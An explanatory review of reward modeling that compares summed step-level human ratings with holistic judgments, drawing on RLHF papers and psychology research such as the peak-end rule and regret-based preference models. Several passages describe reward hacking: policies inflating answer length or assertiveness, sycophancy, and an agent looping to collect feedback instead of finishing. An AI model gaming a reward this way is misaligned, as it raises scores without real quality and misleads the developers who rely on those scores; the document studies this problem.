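# Summed step-level human ratings and holistic judgments in reward modeling

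## Step ratings, whole-output judgments and reward models

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to the output of an AI system, such as an answer, a summary or a worked solution. People can often recognise a good answer, but nobody can write a formula for one, so developers collect human judgments of some outputs, fit a model to them, and use it to score far more outputs than people could read. This practice is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training the language models behind chat assistants.

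Human raters can judge outputs for a reward model in two ways. They can score each step of an output, such as a line of a solution or a clause of a summary, and a formula combines the step scores into one. Or they can judge the whole output, either by giving it a single score or by choosing between two outputs. Which method produces the better reward model depends on the errors people make with each, how the formula combines those errors, and what "better" means.

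### From judgments to a reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the process as a loop. The developer gives a person a query, most often two outputs side by side, and the person returns a label. The developer then fits the reward model to the labels collected so far and trains the AI system (the "policy") to earn higher scores from that model. The changed system's outputs supply the next round of queries.

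For chat assistants, the label is usually a comparison. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows typical interfaces, in which the rater reads a conversation and two candidate replies, then marks a preference on a scale that may have five points (with a tie in the middle) or eight (with no tie). Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which reply the rater preferred.

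A list of winners is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, which gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, it predicts that raters choose A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices raters made more probable under the formula. As Lambert points out, only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score changes none of them.

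A process reward model (PRM) trains on labels for the individual steps of an output and scores each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) trains on one label per output, often from an automatic check of the final answer.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes several ways they are used after training. In best-of-N selection, the AI system writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling uses the same ranking to pick examples for further training. In reinforcement learning, developers use the score of each new answer directly to update the system that wrote it. All three methods favour high-scoring answers, so they also favour whatever the reward model overrates. When this raises scores without improving the quality they are meant to measure, it is called reward hacking.

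### One answer through both methods

Suppose a user asks, "A recipe for 4 people uses 300 g of rice. What will the rice cost for 10 people, at £2 a kilogram?" The right answer is £1.50. An AI system replies in five steps and makes a mistake in the fourth, which should convert 750 g to 0.75 kg.

A step rater sees the question and the reply, split into lines, and labels the lines. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of mathematical solutions, raters could label a step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. No step of the rice answer needs the neutral label, but the label for step 5 still depends on a convention, because the step is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

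| Step | Each step on its own terms | Stop at the first error | Are the steps so far correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The recipe uses 300 g for 4 people. | + | + | + |
| 2. That is 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g each. | + | + | + |
| 3. Ten people need 75 × 10 = 750 g. | + | + | + |
| 4. 750 g is 0.075 kg. | − | − | − |
| 5. The cost is 0.075 × £2 = £0.15. | + | no label | − |

Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of school arithmetic, used the "so far" convention. Raters saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked only the first major mistake. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake correct and every step from there on incorrect.

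If each plus counts as 1 and each minus as −1, the columns add up to 3, 2 and 1. Three raters who understood the answer identically would produce three different totals. None of them recorded a view of the answer as a whole, so whoever chose the formula decides how heavily a slip in units should count against three sound steps.

A holistic rater reads the same text and records a single judgment. It might be 2 out of 5, because a cook who relied on the answer would budget only 15p for rice, or 4 out of 5, because the method is right and the slip is small. The rater weighs the steps mentally, and the score doesn't show how. In a comparison, the rater might see the five-step answer beside one that reads only "£1.50", and choose the short answer because it is right or the longer one because it includes an explanation. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns many such choices into scores, but it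 does not weigh the steps against each other.

Step ratings can be added up at several points. A developer can total the human ratings and train a reward model on the totals. Lightman and colleagues instead trained a PRM on the separate labels and then combined its predictions by multiplying probabilities, one of several alternatives to a sum. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave a weighted reward at the end of each text segment during reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning optimizes accumulated reward, it effectively sums these rewards without anyone computing a total for the answer.

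Reward models can also learn step scores from judgments of whole outputs. In the standard RLHF setting that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, a person compares two whole stretches of behaviour, and the model is fitted on the assumption that each stretch's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps, with later steps sometimes discounted. A reward model that produces step scores may therefore have been trained without any step ratings.

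### Noise, bias, agreement and validity

Suppose the rice answer deserves 6 out of 10 by some standard outside the ratings. Four raters give it 4, 5, 7 and 8. Their errors are −2, −1, +1 and +2, which average to zero, and the scatter in them is noise. Four other raters give 7, 8, 8 and 9. Their ratings are closer together, but their errors average +2, and that consistent error is bias. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same distinction in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, where he defined bias as the average of error and noise as its variability.

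Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise, which gives 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for the scattered panel and 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the tight one. The tight panel is less accurate, and averaging the ratings within each panel widens the gap. The scattered panel's average is 6, the correct rating, while the tight panel's is 8. When raters err independently, the noise variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of raters. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias they share, so the tight panel would still average about 8 with a hundred more raters who had the same bias.

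Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labelling error more finely, into the difficulty of the item, the standing tendencies of the rater, and the noise of the moment. In their illustrations, a rater without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up, while another calls a true statement about Venus true on one occasion and false on the next. Their division helps with a point that the plain words "noise" and "bias" blur. A lenient rater is a source of bias if that person labels everything. In a large mixed pool, with severe raters to offset the lenient ones, the same leniency is just more noise. A step that misleads nearly every reader is different, because no change of raters averages it away. (Within one answer, a rater who is lenient on step 1 is probably lenient on step 2 as well, so step errors are often correlated.)

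Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same item match. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label, but this share can be high by chance when one label is much more common. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 steps correct and 10 incorrect, and they agree on 84 correct steps and 4 incorrect ones. Their agreement is 88%, but two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, explains several coefficients that correct for chance, including Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement achieved beyond chance divided by the agreement possible beyond chance. In this example, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

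Raw agreement percentages can mislead when comparing step ratings with holistic judgments. If most steps are fine, raw agreement on steps can be high even when raters disagree about which steps are bad. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Two raters who pick labels at random with equal odds will agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three, so a raw percentage from a three-label step task isn't comparable with one from an eight-point preference scale.

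Validity is how closely a rating tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose four answers have true quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two raters who reward length both give them 2, 4, 1 and 3. The raters agree perfectly, but their ratings have zero correlation with true quality. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses can likewise share a prejudice and both be wrong. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, concludes that correcting ratings for noise cannot show that they measure what they are meant to measure.

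The opposite case gets less attention. Two other raters score the four answers 1, 3, 2, 5 and 1, 1, 4, 3. They agree on only one answer, but their average scores are 1, 2, 3, 4. Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity, which is fair when others use one person's labels as they stand. When each score combines several ratings, the average has to be reliable, rather than each individual rating.

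All these examples assume a known true quality. Arithmetic has one, but for a summary or a piece of advice, someone has to choose the standard. Chew and colleagues allow for tasks in which each rater has a different true answer.

### Splitting by part and splitting by attribute

A rater can score each of the five steps in the rice answer, or score the whole answer three times, for accuracy, clarity and completeness. Both procedures split one judgment into several and combine the scores with a formula, and people often call either one "decomposed" or "fine-grained".

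Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish the granularity of feedback (whole episode, segment or single step) from its abstraction (the raw behaviour or features of it). Wu and colleagues call these density and category, and their scheme divides feedback by both. Raters marked three kinds of error: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable facts; and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind. The first scores each sub-sentence, the second scores each sentence, and the third scores the whole answer, because missing information has no location in the text and can't be detected by rating the sentences that are present. SummEval, the collection of rated summaries that Narayanan analyses, divides judgments by attribute alone. Its raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

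Much of the psychological evidence on decomposed judgment concerns attributes and only partly applies to steps. A rating form has a fixed list of attributes, whereas the number of steps varies between answers. Unlike attributes such as clarity and accuracy, steps also come in order, and a mistake in one can carry over to later ones, as it does from step 4 to step 5 of the rice answer.

### Three comparisons under similar names

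The relevant comparison is between human step labels and human whole-output judgments, which differ only in the unit being judged. Wu and colleagues come close to this design because they collected error labels and pairwise preferences separately from the same group of workers, though their error labels were also divided by attribute.

Most experiments in mathematics compare human step labels with automatic checks of the final answer. Lightman and colleagues remark that people could "in principle" supply the whole-solution labels for an ORM, but in practice they usually let a program compare final answers. These experiments therefore change both the unit of judgment and the judge. A program doesn't get tired or lenient, but it typically fails by passing solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If the rice answer had kept its mistaken 0.075 kg and then misread the price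 as £20 a kilogram, it would have arrived at £1.50 and passed. A careful step rater would have marked both errors, but these experiments can't show whether a holistic human rater would have noticed them.

Other experiments replace the human step rater with a machine and compare its labels with human step labels or with whole-output labels. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, sort step labels by source into human, automatic and mixed. In a common automatic method, described in *Athena* (2025), a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the share of those completions that reach the right answer. If 7 of 8 completions from step 3 of the rice answer end at £1.50, step 3 gets 0.875. If only 1 of 8 does so from step 4, because it happens to correct the slip, step 4 gets 0.125. These numbers estimate eventual success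 rather than rate the step itself, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that they stay anchored to the final answer. A sound but unusual step would score badly if the model could not continue from it to the right answer.

Lightman and colleagues also used a machine judge, their large PRM, to supply step labels for some small reward models and whole-solution labels for others. Keeping the source of labels constant isolates the unit of judgment, but it doesn't reproduce the errors human raters make when judging whole solutions.

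### Four senses of "beat"

One method can be better than the other on agreement or on validity. Agreement is how closely its raters match one another after correction for chance, and validity is how close its combined score is to true quality. A method can have high agreement and low validity. For the rice answer, raters could agree on all five step labels, but a badly chosen formula could still combine them into a poor score.

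A rating method can also produce a better trained model, but neither agreement nor validity shows whether it does. Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* explains why. Random rater errors largely cancel out with enough data because they contain no pattern to learn, but a learning program picks up systematic errors along with the real patterns. If the test labels come from the same raters, the program is marked correct for reproducing those errors. A fair test therefore needs an outside standard. Lightman and colleagues had each reward model choose among many solutions and counted how often the chosen one had the right final answer. Training a new policy against the reward model is a harsher test, since the policy can drift towards outputs that no rater saw.

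The remaining sense is cost per useful label. Lightman and colleagues argue that step labels need not cost more than whole-solution labels if the rater stops at the first error, because a rater without an answer key has to find a mistake before calling a solution wrong. That seems right for proofs and calculations, but it is much less convincing for essays, where a reader can prefer one draft to another without being able to identify the sentence responsible. Labels also differ in how useful they are. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed raters wrong solutions that their current PRM had scored highly, because labeling an obvious error adds little to what the model has already learned. Five labels from one person's reading of one answer also contain less information than five labels from five people. Suppose the five step ratings for the rice answer take five minutes and a comparison takes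 two. Step ratings then take half as long per label but two and a half times as long per judgment task. Finding out which is the better use of money requires spending the same amount on each and comparing reward models trained on the results.

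## What people weigh when they judge a whole output

In the 1990s, psychologists used film clips, cold water and medical procedures to test whether people judge a whole experience by adding up its parts, and mostly found that they don't. Addition is also the simplest guess about how a holistic rater judges an answer, with every good step raising the overall judgment and every bad one lowering it. If raters did work this way, step ratings and holistic judgments would measure the same thing, and developers could choose between them on noise and cost alone.

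### Adding up moments

*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compares two rules that people might follow when they judge a past experience. Under summation over time, the judgment is the area under the curve of moment-by-moment feeling, so more minutes of misery make an episode worse. Under weighted averaging, the judgment is an average in which some moments count more than others, and length has no effect of its own. There is a logical argument for summation. If someone has a painful injection every day, and nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth, then the badness of the whole series is the sum of the pain of each injection.

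The researchers showed 32 students a series of short, plotless films. Twelve of the films had a short version and a version about three times as long, and each student saw half of the twelve at each length. Six of the twelve were pleasant (penguins diving, a puppy playing with a flower) and six were unpleasant (an amputation, for example). While watching, the students moved a slider to show how they felt. They then rated their overall pleasure or displeasure on a 100-millimetre line.

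Tripling the length of the unpleasant films raised the average displeasure rating only from 55 to 65. Even that rise had another explanation, because viewers' feelings grew worse as the longer films went on. After the researchers controlled for the strongest feeling during a film (the peak) and the final feeling (the end), length correlated with the overall rating at .06 for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones, a result they called duration neglect. Peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at .78 and .69 respectively, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. The long puppy film scored slightly lower than the short one, although viewers' feelings stayed positive almost until it finished.

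These figures need some caution because each student's correlations came from only six films of each kind, and the 100-millimetre line limited ratings to 100, so a rating of 55 could not have tripled.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, avoided the ceiling by asking for a choice. In the short trial, 32 male students each held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

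Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, which contained all the pain of the short one plus more. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short trial. The preference came from the 21 students who reported a clear drop in discomfort at the end, 17 of whom chose the long trial. Of the other 11, five chose it. In a replication without the continuous discomfort readings, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

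Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes from this line of research. Peak and end correlated with overall evaluations at r = 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661), and the effect of duration was close to zero. But the simple average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. The evidence that people don't sum the moments is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore the middle ones.

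### When adding is the right rule

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake, which presupposes that adding is correct. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out the conditions under which it is. They start from three requirements for the total value of an experience:

- Attaching a neutral stretch, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
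- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part with a better part always raises the total, whatever the other parts are.

They prove that these conditions hold if and only if the total ranks experiences by the integral of momentary feeling over time, possibly after a rescaling that never reverses the order of two feelings and keeps neutral at zero. The order in which the moments occur therefore doesn't matter.

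The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and it plainly fails for events. Whether a strenuous walk or a book is the better way to spend an afternoon depends on whether someone spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin handle this by requiring each moment's score to include the effects of what came before. The walk after tennis gets a lower score because the walker is tired.

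Step ratings of the rice answer can break these requirements in two ways. The value of step 5 depends on the mistake in step 4, but a rater who scores step 5 in isolation ignores that mistake. And if every correct step earns a point, adding "£0.15 is the same as 15p" as a sixth step raises the total but contributes nothing to the answer. Step scores are fit for adding only if zero means that a step neither helps nor harms, and if raters take the context into account.

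There is also a reason to doubt that summing step ratings is the right standard, and a holistic judgment that departs from the sum is an error only if it is. Two minutes of pain are worse than one because each minute is bad for the person who feels it, but a reader doesn't benefit from each correct line of a solution in the same way. A rater who gives the same score to a correct five-line solution and a correct ten-line one is neglecting duration, and is probably right to do so.

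### Rereading and comparing

No one rated a text in these experiments, which mostly concern remembered feelings. A rater can reread an answer or watch two clips side by side, so some of the effect may not carry over.

Forgetting explains only part of this. Most people in the cold-water experiment knew which trial had lasted longer but did not use that knowledge when choosing between the trials. Their choices correlated at .80 with which trial they thought caused more overall discomfort, and at only .16 with which they thought lasted longer. Fredrickson and Kahneman also describe an earlier experiment, by Varey and Kahneman, in which people had no pain of their own to remember. They read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second contains everything in the first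 plus five more minutes of discomfort. Peak and end accounted for 94% of the variance in their judgments, and length added 3%.

Observers of real pain also gave little weight to duration. *Back to Bentham?* includes a study of colonoscopies in which the doctors who performed them said whether each patient should have had more anaesthetic. The correlation between their answers and the length of the procedure was .05.

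Side-by-side comparison makes a bigger difference. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report unpublished experiments in which people chose directly between written profiles of a long and a short trial. They almost always chose the one with less pain, although most people failed to favor the less painful one when they judged profiles one at a time. Hearing two options in quick succession did not help in the same way. In another experiment, people heard pairs of unpleasant noises, such as ten seconds at 78 decibels and the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66. They tended to choose the longer noise for repetition, and kept doing so over ten decisions.

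Judging two written answers on one screen is more like judging the written profiles, while judging two robot videos played in turn is more like judging the noises. Giving a long transcript a single mark out of five is most like judging profiles one at a time, so this format is probably the most exposed to peak and end effects. Comparison still offers limited protection. It makes the error obvious when one option contains the other, but this is rarely true of two answers to the same question.

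Raters also know in advance that they will have to judge, and people who know this neglect duration somewhat less. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second study, 96 students ranked the films after seeing all of them. For unpleasant films, the average correlation between length and ranking was .24 among students who knew about the ranking beforehand and .12 among those who found out afterwards.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin also caution that the episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. An AI answer with four good steps and a bad one is such a mixture. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a holistic rater sums the steps, but they don't establish which rule the rater follows instead.

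### Confident tone and length

Some influences on a holistic judgment don't belong to any step. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores for language-model answers captured a wide range of errors but underweighted some important ones, including factual errors and inconsistency. The researchers also generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and raters preferred the more assertive ones.

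Assertiveness also affected the raters when they marked specific errors. This resembles the halo effect, in which an impression of one quality influences judgments of others, as when a well-dressed candidate seems better informed. Rating steps separately therefore does not remove the bias, because the person who marks the errors reads the same confident sentences as the person who gives the overall score. If the tone makes every step look slightly sounder than it is, the step ratings will all err in the same direction.

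*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest effect for length, which has a reputation as the classic bias in preference data. The answers raters chose were consistently but slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected, and the lengths overlapped a great deal. Sentiment and politeness had limited influence on their own, and refusals to answer did not distinguish chosen from rejected responses well.

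A gap in average length doesn't show whether raters like length itself, because longer answers may also contain more of what the user asked for. In that case, preferring them is good judgment. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that varies the suspect feature, as the assertiveness study did. The same test is needed for headings, bullet points, and sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with the rater's own opinions. Raters can notice any of these features before checking a single step, so a halo effect is plausible.

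How much harm a modest bias does depends on how developers use the reward model. Suppose a reward model's score equals quality plus 0.2 times length, where quality and length are unrelated and measured in standard deviations. If a developer picks the best of 100 answers by this score, the winner is on average about half a standard deviation longer than a typical answer, and its quality exceeds the average by only about 2% less than it would without the bias. Reinforcement learning can do more harm because the model being trained can change how long its answers are. Making answers ten standard deviations longer would add 2 points to the score, as much as improving their quality by two standard deviations, and would be much easier. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also offers preliminary evidence that training on preference scores may make a model's outputs disproportionately assertive.

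### The summed-reward assumption

Reinforcement learning often concerns trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as a robot's movements. In the standard setting that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, people compare whole trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses Σr, the sum of a trajectory's step rewards, as its score. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calls this "partial return" and describes it as the dominant model of preferences. The training method therefore assumes the psychologists' summation over time. For most chat assistants this assumption makes no difference, because developers treat a whole reply as a single step and the sum has only one term. It matters when raters compare long sequences of actions.

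Even if people do sum, one preference reveals little about the individual steps. Suppose a trajectory has two steps and a total reward of 3. The steps could be worth 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 each, and every split predicts the same preferences about that trajectory. Verma and Metcalf (2024) point out in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that when labels are scarce, the choice among these splits becomes arbitrary, and a bad choice misleads the system on trajectories that nobody compared.

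Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, spread each trajectory's estimated score evenly over its time steps, which they regard as the weakest assumption available. Verma and Metcalf instead give more of the reward to moments that a separate model found useful for predicting what came next, because they think people attend selectively when they evaluate behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, their method reached success rates of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods needed. Those tests used a hand-coded reward function as the target, so the result supports the method as a way to learn faster but is weak evidence about what people attend to.

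### Regret as an alternative

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people weigh something other than the rewards collected along the way. They propose regret, which measures how much each action reduces the best result still achievable. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a stretch of behaviour is

regret = V(start) − (Σr + V(end)),

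where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onwards.

Suppose two delivery vans each start ten squares from their destination, and each move scores −1. The best possible total from the start is −10. The first van moves two squares closer. It has collected −2 and needs eight more moves, so it can still reach −10 and its regret is 0. The second van moves two squares away. It has also collected −2 but now needs twelve more moves, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either van, since both totals are −2. If regret replaces the sum in the formula, with lower regret better, the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first van.

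Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a game of this kind. They taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour marketplace, to steer a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller values. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

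They scored each model by its average prediction loss, where lower is better. A coin toss would score 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means that summed reward gave the choices people made a typical probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Regret predicted better, but both models leave most of the variation in individual choices unexplained. A further test supports the idea behind regret more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the drive that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

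The choice of model also affected what a system learned. Training on the regret assumption produced near-optimal driving more often than training on the summed-reward assumption when the set of human preferences was small, though both did well with large sets. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, it performed worse than a van moving at random.

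A weakness of the summed-reward model is that preferences between outputs of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to every step score. If every move in two equally long drives earns 2 more points, both totals rise by the same amount, so the model predicts the same preferences. But a van that used to lose a point per move now gains one, and its best plan is to drive around forever. The regret model rules out the changed rewards because they would imply different preferences.

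These results don't rule out adding up step ratings, because the regret of a trajectory is also a sum over its steps. The difference is in the quantity being summed. In the rice answer, suppose that later steps never correct earlier ones. The first three steps keep the right answer within reach, so each has zero regret. Step 4 puts it out of reach and so has positive regret, while step 5 does no further harm and has none. If extra steps carry no penalty, a correct solution has zero regret at any length, so padding does not improve its score. Step ratings of this kind could be closer to a holistic judgment than ratings of each line on its own. Whether people naturally rate steps this way is a question about feedback on single actions.

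The rater must also know what a good alternative would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they have little expertise. They deliberately made this hard in their game. A mathematician marking a school exercise can easily tell which step is wrong, but someone reading an unfamiliar proof may only be able to tell that there is a mistake somewhere.

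### Changing what raters weigh

The rule behind a holistic preference can partly change. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to move people towards one model or the other in a similar delivery game. In the first experiment, some people saw each drive's summed reward, others saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices moved significantly towards whichever number they saw.

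That method needs the true rewards, which developers don't have in practice, so the researchers also trained ten people to compare drives by summed reward and ten to compare them by regret. Each group's choices fitted its intended model better than an untrained group's did. But when people were trained in one game and made comparisons in another, only the summed-reward training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar setting. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

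Preferences that conformed more closely to a preference model did not always produce a better reward function. In the first teaching experiment, when the learning algorithm assumed regret, preferences from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal driving more often than preferences from untrained people. When both the training and the algorithm used summed reward instead, the results were comparatively poor.

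These were small experiments on a grid game, but they suggest that a holistic label depends on the question, the display and the instructions as well as on what the rater values. It may also depend on how raters think the label will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm.

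### What no single step shows

The strongest reason to ask for a holistic judgment is that the value of a step can depend on other steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built reward models for this case in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on earlier events as well as the current situation and action. In one of their simulated tasks, a treasure is worth nothing unless the agent has already collected a key. A step score based only on the agent's present position can't be right, because the value of reaching the treasure depends on whether the agent has the key.

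Early and colleagues gave their reward models a memory that each step updates and that helps determine the step's reward. They trained the models on scores for whole trajectories. On the key task, a model that scored steps independently and added them up predicted the total with a mean squared error of 7.8, while the three models with memory had errors between 0.4 and 0.5. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before the best model overall did as badly as the independent model did with correct ones.

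A program generated the scores in these experiments, so the results show that such rewards can be learned from whole-trajectory labels, but not whether people's judgments have this form. Early and colleagues suggest that the memory could represent either a fact about the world, such as possession of the key, or something in the rater's mind, such as a mood soured by an early blunder. The scores alone can't show whether a reward model has learned the first, which is a legitimate part of quality, or the second, which is a bias.

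In written answers, coherence plays the same role as the key. Two openings, one for a policy and one against it, can be combined with two conclusions, one for and one against, to make four short essays. Two of these essays are consistent and two contradict themselves. If each opening and conclusion has a fixed score, and an essay's score is the sum of its parts, the consistent pair has the same combined total as the contradictory pair, because each pair uses both openings and both conclusions. No set of fixed scores can therefore rank both consistent essays above both contradictory ones.

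A step rater can avoid this result by comparing the conclusion with the opening and marking the conclusion down if the two conflict. Two of the labelling conventions for the rice answer already depend on earlier steps in this way. But the rater is then judging how the parts fit together, which is a holistic judgment of the answer so far. This judgment gets harder as the answer grows, because a late step may conflict with any earlier one. Some faults, such as the missing information that Wu and colleagues had to score on the whole answer, don't naturally belong to any step.

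A holistic rater has all the text needed to notice such faults, but may not give them enough weight. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found that overall preference scores under-represented some errors, including inconsistency, so asking raters to judge the whole output doesn't guarantee that they will give coherence much weight.

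## What people express when they rate single steps

A person who puts a plus beside one step of an answer can mean at least four things by it, although the plus looks easier to interpret than a mark for the whole answer. They may mean that the step is correct, that it makes progress towards the goal, that it is better than they expected, or that it contributed to the result. Suppose an AI system usually gets prices wrong, and it answers the question about rice in four steps.

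| Step | Correct | Makes progress | Better than expected | Contributed to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten people are 2.5 times as many as four. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. 300 g is about 10.6 ounces. | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3. 300 g of rice costs 60p, or 15p a person. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Rice for ten people costs £1.50. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four steps are true. Step 1 makes progress by starting a sensible method, but the system then abandons that method, so the final answer doesn't rely on the step. Step 2 is a pointless digression. Step 3 correctly does a kind of calculation that this system usually gets wrong. The columns add up to 4, 3, 0 and 2.

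Progress ratings are the easiest of the four to add. If each score measures how much a step reduces the remaining work, and is negative when the step adds work, the scores sum to the work remaining at the start minus the work remaining at the end, whatever route the answer took. Correctness ratings only count true statements, so padding an answer with more of them raises the total.

When raters score each step against what they expect from the system, the scores can be added as long as that expectation stays fixed. The total then measures how far the answer beat the system's usual standard. But expectations rise as a system improves, so totals from different stages of training aren't comparable, and a flawless answer from a system that is always flawless scores zero. Ratings of regret avoid this by comparing each step with the best one available. Ratings of each step's contribution add up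 only if raters treat them as shares of a single result, which is hard when steps depend on each other.

### Feedback as a label

Most of the evidence on what people express when they rate single steps comes from experiments in which they trained simulated animals, game players or robots. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER fits a model that predicts the person's feedback for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding in the feedback it expects later. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects, so the feedback is a direct label on the action.

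Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained agents on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the other methods cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents did better than a standard learning algorithm over the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version caught up. People's ratings of single actions were therefore informative, at least when the agent treated them as labels.

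### Why circling can pay more than finishing

A conventional reinforcement learning agent would treat the same key presses as rewards and try to maximize their total over time. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a task that shows how this can go wrong. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. It should walk up two tiles and then right two to a house in the top right corner, staying out of the garden that covers the other four tiles.

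Suppose the owner gives +1 for every right move, including leaving the garden, and −1 for every wrong one. Walking straight to the house earns 4 points and ends the session. But on the tile just before the house, the dog can instead turn down into the garden, go down again, and step left to where it started. This loop earns

1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2,

and the dog can still walk to the house afterwards for the usual 4. One lap before finishing raises the total to 6. If there is no time limit and later rewards count as much as early ones, the best plan is never to finish. A bigger prize at the house doesn't help, because enough laps will exceed any finite prize. If the owner had scored progress, the loop would have earned nothing, since a dog that returns to its starting point has lost all the ground it gained.

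In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each rated 24 single moves, which they were told came from different dogs, on a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Their average ratings for the moves in the loop added up to +1.20. Ho and colleagues also asked them what dogs like, and 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. The ratings of 36 people created at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating, judging by what those same people said dogs like.

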